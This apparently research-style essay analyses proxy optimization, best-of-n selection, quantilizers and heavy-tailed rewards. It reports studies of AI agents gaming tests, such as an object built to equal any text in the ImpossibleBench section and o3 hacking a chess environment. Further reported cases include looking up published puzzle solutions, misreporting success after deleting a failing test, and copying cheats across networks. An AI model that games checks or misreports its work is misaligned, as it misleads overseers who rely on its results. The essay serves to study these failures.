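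Choosing an assumption is difficult because dependence between error and quality allows almost any outcome. Normal errors can lead to selecting the best candidate, an average one or the worst one, depending on how the spread of the errors varies with quality. The tail of the error alone does not determine which of these will happen, so we also have to find out how good the candidates with the largest overestimates are.

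The reply also questions whether a random draw is a safe standard of comparison. A random plan from a system that can't do much is usually harmless, but one from a system capable of large effects on the world might be a catastrophe. In that case, a search would need to do much better than random to be safe.

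## What happens when many candidates tie at the top score?

Many proxies have a maximum that ordinary candidates can reach. A patch can't do better than pass every test, and an answer can't get more than 10 out of 10. Once several candidates have the maximum score, the proxy can't rank them. If the search then picks one at random, searching longer doesn't change the winner's average quality, because the winner is still a random draw from the candidates that reach the maximum.

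When many candidates tie at the maximum score, even a small search is likely to reach it. If a judge gives 10 out of 10 to a fifth of a model's answers, a search over five answers finds at least one 10 67% of the time, and a search over 20 finds one 99% of the time.

A cap can prevent large errors from determining which candidate wins. In the earlier example of an otherwise perfect scorer with a bug that affects one candidate in 10,000, the winner of a search over 100,000 candidates had an average true value of about 0. Suppose the designers cap every score at 2.33, which about 1% of candidates reach without the bug. About a thousand candidates then tie at the cap, and the bug affects only about ten of them. The winner's average true value rises to about 2.6. If the scorer had no bug, however, the cap would lower the winner's average true value, which would be 4.4 in the same search without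 a cap.

The assumption that ties are broken at random does not always hold. In Anthropic's procedure for choosing patches, a scoring model picks among the patches that pass the visible tests. That model's score then becomes the proxy, and the tail of its distribution matters as it would for any other proxy.

### Honest passes and false positives

Suppose each candidate has probability p of passing a test by doing the job and probability q of passing without doing it. The second kind of pass is a *false positive*, which may come from deliberate cheating or from a mistake that the test misses.

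A candidate that has passed is a false positive with probability q/(p + q). Choosing at random among several passing candidates doesn't change this. So if anything passes, the winner is a false positive with probability q/(p + q), whatever n is. This table keeps q at 0.1% and varies the difficulty of the task:

| Chance of an honest pass (p) | Chance that a winner that passed is a false positive | Average number of candidates until one passes |
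|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 909 |
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

The test has the same flaw in every row. False positives take over on hard tasks only because honest passes become rare.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the matching formula for success. If a share s of candidates pass and a share a both pass and are correct, a search over N candidates returns a correct one with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor, which equals p/(p + q), is the upper limit on this probability for any N. The second is the probability that at least one candidate passes. The proof treats a random choice among the passing candidates as a choice of the first one to arrive, so the formula also holds for a programmer who requests patches one at a time and stops at the first that passes.

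The number of candidates still affects how often a search ends in a false positive, because sometimes no candidate passes. With p at 0.01% and q at 0.1%, 0.5% of searches over five candidates end in a false positive, compared with 6% over 64 and 61% over a thousand. A small search on a very hard task is fairly safe because usually nothing passes, but restarting it until something does removes that safety. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) similarly concludes that, with reward models, the chance of accepting a bad answer on difficult prompts grows with the number of candidates.

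Lowering q/(p + q) requires a better test, even if that test rejects some good work. Suppose a stricter test rejects half of the honest solutions and nine tenths of the false positives. If p was 10% and q was 0.1%, the chance of a false positive falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the search needs about twice as many candidates. For this reason, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) argues that, with many samples, a verifier can miss correct solutions as long as the ones it accepts are reliable.

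### Why false positives build up

The share of false positives among winners that pass doesn't depend on n for any one task, but it does across a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p at 10%, and half are hard, with p at 0.01%, while q is 0.1% for both.

| Candidates per task | Easy tasks with a pass | Hard tasks with a pass | Share of passing winners that are false positives |
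|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 66% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% | 37% |

Short searches pass mostly easy tasks. Longer ones add passes almost entirely on hard tasks, where most passes are false.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and accepted solutions that passed its original tests. They then ran the accepted solutions on a much larger set of tests to see which were correct. One incorrect solution, which was supposed to select the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers. It had passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

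The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues traced to the mixture of easy and hard problems. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference. Much of the overall effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. When they gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even if computation was free.

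They also found that some weak models could never match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's single attempts were correct more often than those models' passing solutions.

A high number of attempts before the first pass is a warning sign. If a solution first passes after N attempts, the pass rate is probably around 1/N. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this estimate to calculate the chance that the pass is a false positive. When q is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% for a pass that took ten attempts and 50% for one that took 500. Human experts checked accepted answers to mathematics problems and found that false positives were more common among those that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

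The same arithmetic applies to a system that searches for discoveries. As it uses up the easy ones, p falls, and *NOVA* (2026) shows that most newly accepted results can then be invalid even when the false positive rate is low. If the system builds on its earlier results, those errors also affect what it proposes next.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

When p is zero, every pass is a false positive. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one version, a single test required the wrong result, and in the other, two tests contradicted each other. Agents were told to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flaw.

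GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests conflicted. One of its solutions created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it could match two different expected answers. On algorithm puzzles with one wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

A limit on the number of candidates offers little protection at a rate of 76%, since a single run will probably cheat. (Each run allowed several submissions, up to ten on some tasks, with feedback on failures. Across all models, allowing more than one raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.)

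Instructions changed these rates greatly. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and request human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced performance on the original tasks.

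Zhong and colleagues also found that the easier the original task, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut. If so, q falls as tasks get harder, and the constant-q table overstates how quickly false positives become the majority. They still become the majority if p falls faster than q.

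Chess gives a starker example of a task that models can't win honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs.

### Measured rates of cheating

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of passes that involved cheating. The study gave 22 models web access and 23 computer security puzzles, each with a hidden string to find. With no instructions about cheating, 78 of 210 passes, or 37%, involved it, most often through a search for a published solution. The share was 8 of 10 for GPT-5.4 and 4 of 19 for GPT-5.5. These counts are rough, because each model tried each puzzle only once.

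A prompt that listed forbidden shortcuts and threatened automatic failure cut the share to 6%. The models also solved 34% of the puzzles honestly, up from 26%. Some of the runs that would have cheated may have found a real solution instead, which would lower q and raise p.

Newer models differ widely in how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report this rate, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored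 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

If each of 100 independent runs has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. Suppose the score is pass or fail, half of all runs pass honestly, and every run that cheats passes. If the winner is picked at random from the runs that pass, it will be a run that cheated only about 1.6% of the time. If the score had no cap and cheating always earned more than honest work, the winner would be a run that cheated about 55% of the time.

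The 55% figure is also correct only if every run is equally likely to cheat, and rates can differ greatly between scenarios. A model with an average of 0.8% might cheat in 20% of runs on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others. A hundred runs on that one scenario would almost certainly include cheating. Best of n draws all its candidates for the same task, so the chance that one of them cheats depends on the rate for that task, not the average. Kouremetis and colleagues cite results from the evaluation organisation METR, which found cheating in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks.

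Rates from ordinary use can help show whether test results are typical. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

Agents that can see each other's work are not independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of them in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. In such a group, the first false positive raises q for the agents that see it, so a rate measured on isolated agents can be far too low.

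### Quantilizers and satisficing

Under a pass-or-fail score, best of n can make a candidate at most 1/(p + q) times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however large n is. The limit of n times still applies. The 1/(p + q) limit is about 10 on the easiest task in the first table and about 900 when p is 0.01%, so it restricts selection least on the hardest tasks.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes fixing the ceiling in advance. A quantilizer ranks options by score and draws at random from the top fraction f of the base distribution. No option becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so if some non-negative cost averages C for a random draw from that distribution, it averages at most C/f under the quantilizer. A 1% quantilizer can raise the expected cost by at most a factor of 100. The designers don't have to know what the cost is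 or which options carry it. Taylor also proves that, among all rules with this guarantee for every possible cost, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

Best of 100 has the same worst-case factor of 100 as a 1% quantilizer, and the two differ in practice mainly when the search grows. A quantilizer that examines a million candidates to locate the top 1% still has a factor of 100, while the bound for best of n rises to a million.

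In the hard task, p is 0.01% and q is 0.1%, so only about a ninth of the top 1% pass. A 1% quantilizer therefore returns a false positive 10% of the time, an honest pass 1% of the time and a failure the other 89%. A search that continues until something passes returns a false positive 91% of the time. The quantilizer is safer because it can return a failed candidate instead of searching until one passes.

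A quantilizer can't help much when bad options are common. If three quarters of a model's attempts pass by cheating and none pass honestly, every attempt in the top 1% is a cheat. The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm is also relative to C, the expected harm of a random draw from the base distribution, so random draws must already be fairly safe.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficer that draws from the base distribution until a candidate reaches its threshold behaves like a quantilizer whose f is the share of candidates that reach it. But a quantilizer's f is set in advance, while a satisficer sets only a minimum score, so its selectivity depends on how rare such candidates are. If only one candidate in a million reaches the threshold, the satisficer's ceiling is a factor of a million.

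A threshold also doesn't specify where the options come from, so a satisficer could accept a good enough plan that a much more powerful search produced. And a cap produces ties only if the optimizer selects on the capped score itself, when it may instead rank options by something finer. In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the score could not exceed 1, but the agent could still raise its expected score by making success slightly more certain.

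Zhang and colleagues recommend another deliberate limit for training with heavy-tailed rewards, a penalty on Rényi divergence. At infinite order, this divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability has risen, so a quantilizer limits it too. In their experiments, penalizing higher-order Rényi divergence kept proxy scores more closely aligned with true rewards than penalizing KL divergence did.

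Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strength of selection to each prompt and recommend more caution when scores have a "heavy tail". Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they use the term in a different sense, to mean that many candidates score close to 1. They model the chance of scoring within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ) and estimate κ from the scores for each prompt. Under this model, 63% of candidates score above 0.99 when κ = 10, compared with one in 10,000 when κ = ½.

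All these scores have a ceiling, so none are heavy-tailed in the sense of a power law or a log-normal distribution. In the formula for the three limits of the maximum, the shape parameter ξ is −κ, so Hsu and colleagues' heaviest tails are the furthest from a power law. Under a power law, the winning score may be far above the runner-up's, but when κ is large, the leading candidates are nearly tied and a tiny error in the score can decide which one wins.

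## Does selecting on one score push the unscored features to extremes?

A candidate has many features that its score doesn't measure. A patch scored only on the tests it passes also has a length, a running time and side effects on other programs. Stuart Russell addressed such features in an online discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), where he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them.

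Selecting on one score often pushes unscored features to extremes, but not always. Changing a variable unconnected to the score doesn't raise it, so an unscored feature moves only if it is statistically linked to the score, or if sacrificing some of it frees resources that raise the score.

Best of n selects only on score, so once we know the winner's score, its other features follow the same distribution as those of any candidate with that score. What those features are like at very high scores depends on how features vary together in the base distribution.

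### Independent and correlated features

Suppose each candidate has a thousand independent, standard normal features, and the score is one of them. The highest of a million scores averages 4.86, but the winner's other 999 features are no more extreme than a random candidate's. This is true for any number of candidates and any feature distribution, as long as the features are independent.

If the score is a sum of normal features, selection moves the winner only in the direction the score measures, and combinations of features at right angles to that direction stay typical. For a sum of 100 independent features, the best of a million candidates has a total 4.86 standard deviations above average, but is only about half a standard deviation above average in each feature.

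Suppose an unscored normal feature has correlation ρ with the score. Its average in the highest-scoring of n candidates is ρ · m(n), where m(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. If ρ is 0.3, the feature shifts by 0.7 standard deviations with 64 candidates and by 1.5 with a million. At any given score, its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²), or 0.95 here. The chance that the feature is more than three standard deviations above average rises from 0.13% in a random candidate to about 0.9% in the best of 64 and 5% in the best of a million.

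Selection can also shift only a limited number of features this way. If the unscored features are independent of one another, the squares of their correlations with the score can't add up to more than 1. At most four can have a correlation of 0.5, or a hundred a correlation of 0.1, so selection can move a few features moderately or many slightly.

### A shared scale

A tourist who picks the city with the most museums will probably end up in a city that also has many buses and burglaries, because all three counts depend on a shared scale, the city's population. These counts rise together, so they are correlated, but a shared scale can also link uncorrelated features.

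The standard example is the multivariate t distribution. Each candidate's features are independent standard normal draws, all divided by the same random number √q, where νq follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When q is close to zero, all the features become large at once, some positive and others negative, so they remain uncorrelated if ν is above 2. Each feature alone follows the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution.

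Ding (2016), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution*, gives a short proof of what a high score implies in this case. If one feature has the value s, each uncorrelated feature follows a t-distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of

√((ν + s²) / (ν + 1)).

With 3 degrees of freedom, the scale of each unscored feature is 1 at a score of 1 but √(103/4), or about 5, at a score of 10. For independent normal features it would be 1 at both. Roughly one candidate in 940 scores above 10, so a moderate search can reach this level:

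| Candidates (n) | Score that one candidate in n exceeds | Scale of each unscored feature at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 103 | 52 |

The average of each unscored feature stays at zero because high and low values are equally likely. If true value rises in proportion to the feature, the gains and losses cancel on average. But for many features, such as room temperature or the dose of a medicine, both extremes are bad. Suppose a feature does damage when it is above 5 or below −5. It is in that range for 1.5% of random candidates but 38% of candidates with a score of 10.

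A plan's scored and unscored effects may well share a scale. A plan that moves a lot of money or involves many people can score very highly and also have large effects on things nobody scored. If so, picking the best-scoring plan tends to pick a big plan.

### Tail dependence

Statisticians describe this kind of link with the *coefficient of tail dependence*. It is the probability that one feature is in its top fraction p, given that another is in its own top fraction p, in the limit as p goes to zero. Two features are *tail dependent* if this limit is positive.

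*Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient for both distributions. It is zero for normal features at any correlation below 1. For the multivariate t, it is

2 · T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))),

where T(x) is the probability that a t-distributed variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With 3 degrees of freedom and no correlation, this comes to 12%. By symmetry, there is also a 12% chance that the second feature is in its bottom fraction p.

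Ordinary correlation is therefore a poor guide to how often two features are extreme together. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its top 1%, the other is in its top 1% about 13% of the time. For the top millionth, this falls to less than 0.5%. The uncorrelated t features are more likely to be extreme together than these correlated normal ones.

Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, show that correlation measured only among extreme cases is an unreliable measure of tail dependence, because it can vanish in the limit when tail dependence doesn't, or persist when tail dependence vanishes. They study financial markets, where joint extremes are familiar. On 19 October 1987, for example, every company in the Dow Jones index lost value. *Transport Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2020) notes that critics see the assumption of normal dependence,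 which leaves out such joint extremes, as a leading cause of the 2008 subprime crisis.

According to *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, a tail dependence coefficient of zero does not mean that the features are independent in the tail. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.5, candidates in the top millionth by score still average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in the other feature, which is unusual but far less extreme than their scores.

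Developers can look for a shared scale by checking whether unscored features vary more among high scorers than among other candidates. In the t example, the difference is already twofold at the score that one candidate in 64 exceeds. This check would miss a rare type of candidate with a much larger scale if no candidate of that type appeared in the test.

### Trade-offs under a shared budget

Unscored features can also fall because they need the same resources as scored ones. In the argument about edge instantiation, for example, making each smiley face larger leaves fewer resources for making more faces.

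*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this. The state of the world has several attributes, each with a minimum, and people prefer more of each. A cost function that rises with every attribute determines which states are feasible. People give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the state continuously, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value.

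They show that if this process settles on a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score.

This result doesn't show that people are worse off, since the gains in scored attributes might be worth the sacrifice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers that question. It assumes that the true utility, the proxy and the cost function are all continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they depend on. Under these assumptions, two conditions are equivalent:

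- For every utility level u, the states that are affordable and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who keeps going in one direction eventually finds states that are either unaffordable or worth less than u. (This condition ignores the minimums.)
- For every level u, every incomplete proxy and every unscored attribute, full optimization leaves people with a utility of u or less, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

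Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy the first condition. The condition holds, for example, if cost and utility are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, the marginal cost of each attribute never gets close to zero, and each attribute's benefit per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute increases.

The theorem describes only the limit of optimization and gives no rate. As the philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*, rates would require further assumptions about the path that the optimizer takes. Neth's own example shows how much can depend on the last steps. There are two features, happiness x and beauty y, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. True value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. In Neth's version neither feature can fall below zero. The last two rows of this table show what happens if beauty has no such minimum:

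| Happiness (proxy score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.6 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 4.30 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| 4.32 | −5.2 | −0.9 |

The score can approach but never reach 4.322. An optimizer that stops at 4, or 93% of that limit, loses only a tenth of the best possible true value. Most of the loss comes from the last 2% of the score, where each tiny gain in happiness requires giving up a lot of beauty.

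Neth also objects that the theorem shows harm only when the minimums are low enough, and they may not be. With both minimums at zero, fully optimizing the proxy gives a true value of 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each feature, but a gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm under such a function too.

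Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unscored feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, people end up worse off than they started if the optimization settles on a final state. This is a more convincing reason to worry because it requires only that the present state is reasonably well-rounded, but it is still a claim about the end of the process.

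### How soon best of n meets the trade-off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot changes the state directly, whereas best of n can only select from the candidates it samples. The loss therefore appears at a smaller n when the base distribution more often produces candidates that score well but do poorly on the unscored attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. They find that when the designers score only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers score.

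To turn this into a best-of-n search, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that each candidate is drawn uniformly at random from the allocations that use the whole budget. A random candidate has an average true utility of 17.0, compared with 20 for the best allocation. The winner's average true utility is 17.2 with two candidates, 17.0 with five, 16.0 with 64 and 15.0 with a thousand, and it never falls below 14.1 however large the search.

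Limiting the number of candidates offers little protection here, because ordinary candidates already differ in how much of the unscored features they trade for a higher score. But the harm is modest and easy to detect in small tests. A much larger loss requires unscored features that can fall much further and candidates that sacrifice that much of them. Such candidates may be rare.

Two further results favour limited optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can keep the unscored attributes at their starting values, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. They also prove that small increases in the proxy from the starting state raise true utility if the proxy covers the attributes with the most benefit per unit of resources and the robot doesn't waste any.

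Even a proxy that scores every attribute can be dangerous, because it may weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. A restaurant's AI system might score both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that, if the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true value down to a level η or lower exactly when at least one efficient state is worth η or less. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls.

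Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can be almost right almost everywhere and still be disastrous in the limit. For any continuous true value on a bounded, continuous space of states, they construct such a proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the proxy has its maximum there. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

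A search over n candidates has at most an np chance of landing on a spike that covers a share p of the base distribution, so a small search is very unlikely to hit a tiny spike. Shared scales and trade-offs are harder to avoid because they can affect a large share of the candidates.

### Almost every candidate is unusual in some way

Even a randomly chosen candidate is nearly always extreme in some respect if it has many features, so an extreme feature isn't necessarily a warning sign. If the features are independent and normal, the chance that at least one lies more than three standard deviations from its average is 3% with ten features, 24% with a hundred and 93% with a thousand.

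With a thousand features, the most extreme one in a random candidate is about 3.4 standard deviations from average, while the winning score in a best-of-1,000 search is only 3.2 above average. Selection also hardly changes the overall distance from the average candidate, combining all thousand features. That distance is about 31.6 standard deviations for a random candidate and about 32.0 for the best of a million, if the score is one of the features.

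So a strange feature in the winner is weak evidence that selection has gone wrong, because random candidates have strange features too, and if those candidates are mostly harmless, so are most of their strange features. Counting how many features are extreme at once is more informative. With independent normal features, about three in a thousand unscored features are more than three standard deviations from the mean, both in a random candidate and in the winner. In the t example, the average share of features above 3 or below −3 is 6% in a random candidate, but 59% among the unscored features of a candidate with a score of 10.

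### The option space each side needs

The bounded-search objection holds if candidates' unscored features have little to do with their scores, or have only the modest correlations with them that normal distributions allow. It can also hold when higher scores come at the expense of unscored features, as long as harmful sacrifices are rare in the base distribution or the attributes people care about can't fall far. Patches to a single function may meet these conditions, since they usually have limited room to affect anything else.

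The case for expecting extreme behaviour from a small search depends on a base distribution where harmful sacrifices are common or candidates differ greatly in scale. It also depends on true value falling when the unscored features become extreme. Plans for running a company fit these conditions better, because some are thousands of times larger than others and they all compete for money and staff. Without such a base distribution, the case requires an optimizer that comes close to the highest possible score, perhaps by adjusting many features directly, as gradient methods do.

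## Do real optimizers reach further than n independent samples?

Best of n draws its candidates independently, whereas many optimizers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. A coding agent revises its patch after seeing which tests failed, and training uses scores to update the model that writes the patches. With the same number of evaluations, these methods can reach much further than best of n, but only if the scores of some candidates help predict the scores of others.

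### Search without structure

A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million possible codes. If it gives no feedback until the whole code is right, 1,000 different attempts have a 0.1% chance of opening it, regardless of their order. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 60 attempts are always enough.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, by Wolpert and Macready, proves that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. Averaging this way is equivalent to giving each candidate an independent random score, so the scores seen so far don't help predict the score of a new candidate. In this setting, no search method does better on average with n evaluations than n independent samples would.

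Almost all the assignments in that average are patternless, but the scorers people use have structure. A reward model, for example, usually gives similar scores to two texts that differ by one word, so a high-scoring text is a better starting point than a random one. An optimizer can reach further than n independent samples only by using structure of this kind.

### Repeated selection

Suppose a search makes 100 random variants of an average candidate, keeps the one with the highest score, makes 100 variants of that, and so on. In the ideal case, each variant changes the score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 gains 2.5 standard deviations on average, so ten rounds gain about 25. The best of 1,000 independent draws, which takes the same number of evaluations, averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

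Part of the difference is that the sum of ten random changes varies more than a single change. If each independent draw also consisted of ten random changes, with no selection between them, the best of 1,000 draws would average 10.2. Matching the repeated search would then take about 10^15 draws.

The rule that no outcome becomes more than n times as likely applies to each round separately. Over ten rounds of best of 100, the limits multiply to 100^10, or 10^20, so the rule no longer offers much protection against a one-in-a-billion plan.

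Real searches fall short of the ideal because the room for improvement usually shrinks. If the spread of the changes halves every round, the total gain never exceeds 5.0. Variants may also fall back towards the average, as a rewritten essay often loses some of what made the original good. Suppose scores are standard normal and each variant keeps 90% of its parent's lead over the average, plus just enough random variation to keep the overall spread the same. Ten rounds of picking the best of 100 then reach 7.1, and no number of rounds gets past 10.9 on average. Still, only about one random candidate in two trillion scores above 7.1.

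A search can also stop at a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours even though better ones exist elsewhere. If every candidate has 100 neighbours and neighbours' scores are unrelated, one candidate in 101 is a local optimum, so the search soon stops, but it can climb for longer if neighbours tend to have similar scores.

The effect of errors depends on whether they persist. Suppose each change affects true value and error independently and by equally variable amounts. Ten rounds of picking the best of 100 changes then raise true value by 17.7. If the error is fresh noise in every measurement, like a test that sometimes fails by chance, only the last round's error remains, and the final score is about 1.8 too high. If the error is a lasting fault in the scorer, such as a bonus for length, it accumulates every round, and the final score is 17.7 too high.

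Feedback doesn't always make much difference. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on impossible coding tasks, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the cheating rate only slightly.

### Following a gradient

The *gradient* of a score is the direction in which it rises fastest. Suppose a candidate has 1,000 independent, standard normal features, and its score is their sum divided by √1,000, which makes the score standard normal too. A search can find the gradient with 1,001 evaluations by scoring one candidate, then rescoring it after changing each feature separately. Raising all 1,000 features of an average candidate by one standard deviation gives a score of √1,000, or about 32. The best of 1,001 random candidates scores 3.2 on average, and random sampling would need about 10^219 draws to match the gradient method.

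No single feature of this candidate is unusual. Its distance from the average is about √1,000, the same as a typical random candidate's. It has an extreme score only because every feature deviates in the direction that raises the score. If the scorer is a neural network, anyone with access to its internals can compute the whole gradient at once, without testing features one by one.

Following a gradient isn't harmful in itself. If true value and error both depend linearly on the features, are equally variable and are uncorrelated, a move of the same length raises each by about 22, the same even split as best of n gives with normal distributions. But a simple relationship that holds among ordinary candidates may fail 20 or 30 standard deviations out, where the scorer had no training examples. Random sampling rarely gets far enough for this to matter.

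Noise limits gradient methods too. In the linear example, each feature changes the score by only about 0.03. If the measured changes contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated direction is mostly noise, and the same move reaches a score of about 9.5 instead of 32. When the score is nonlinear, the gradient is reliable only near the point where it was measured, so the search has to keep measuring it and may end at a local optimum. Text is made of tokens (words or fragments of words), and there are no small steps from one token to another, so a gradient can suggest which replacements to try, but the search still has to check them.

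### Training on rare outputs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best of n selects from the base distribution without changing it.

Suppose training raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to 1% and scales everything else down slightly. The KL divergence from the base distribution is

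0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

Best of 2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, but it can at most double the output's probability, from one in a billion to two in a billion. Training made the output ten million times as likely with a smaller KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a small search would be likely to find what the trained model produces.

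Developers often train a model to maximize its average proxy score minus a penalty, β times its KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model's output close to the kind of text on which the scorer is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about when this works.

They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. To construct it, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, for any fixed c. Those scores all exceed t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(S > t)), where P(S > t) is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches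 zero as t rises.

Take the Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and minimum 1, whose average is 2, and set c to 10:

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | New average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

In the last row, the average score is 11 times the original, yet someone who inspected 10,000 outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

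Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible with light tails. A bound on the KL divergence also bounds the average, and the average returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 · KL). Raising the probability of the top billionth of a standard normal distribution to 1% still requires only 0.15 nats, but it increases the average by just 0.06. The largest possible increase for 0.15 nats is 0.55.

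Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes one token at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. With the right next-token probabilities, a model could therefore produce any distribution over texts.

Together, these results give a version of catastrophic Goodhart for training. If error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. As that divergence approaches zero, the model's average true value approaches that of the original. This argument doesn't require true value and error to be independent.

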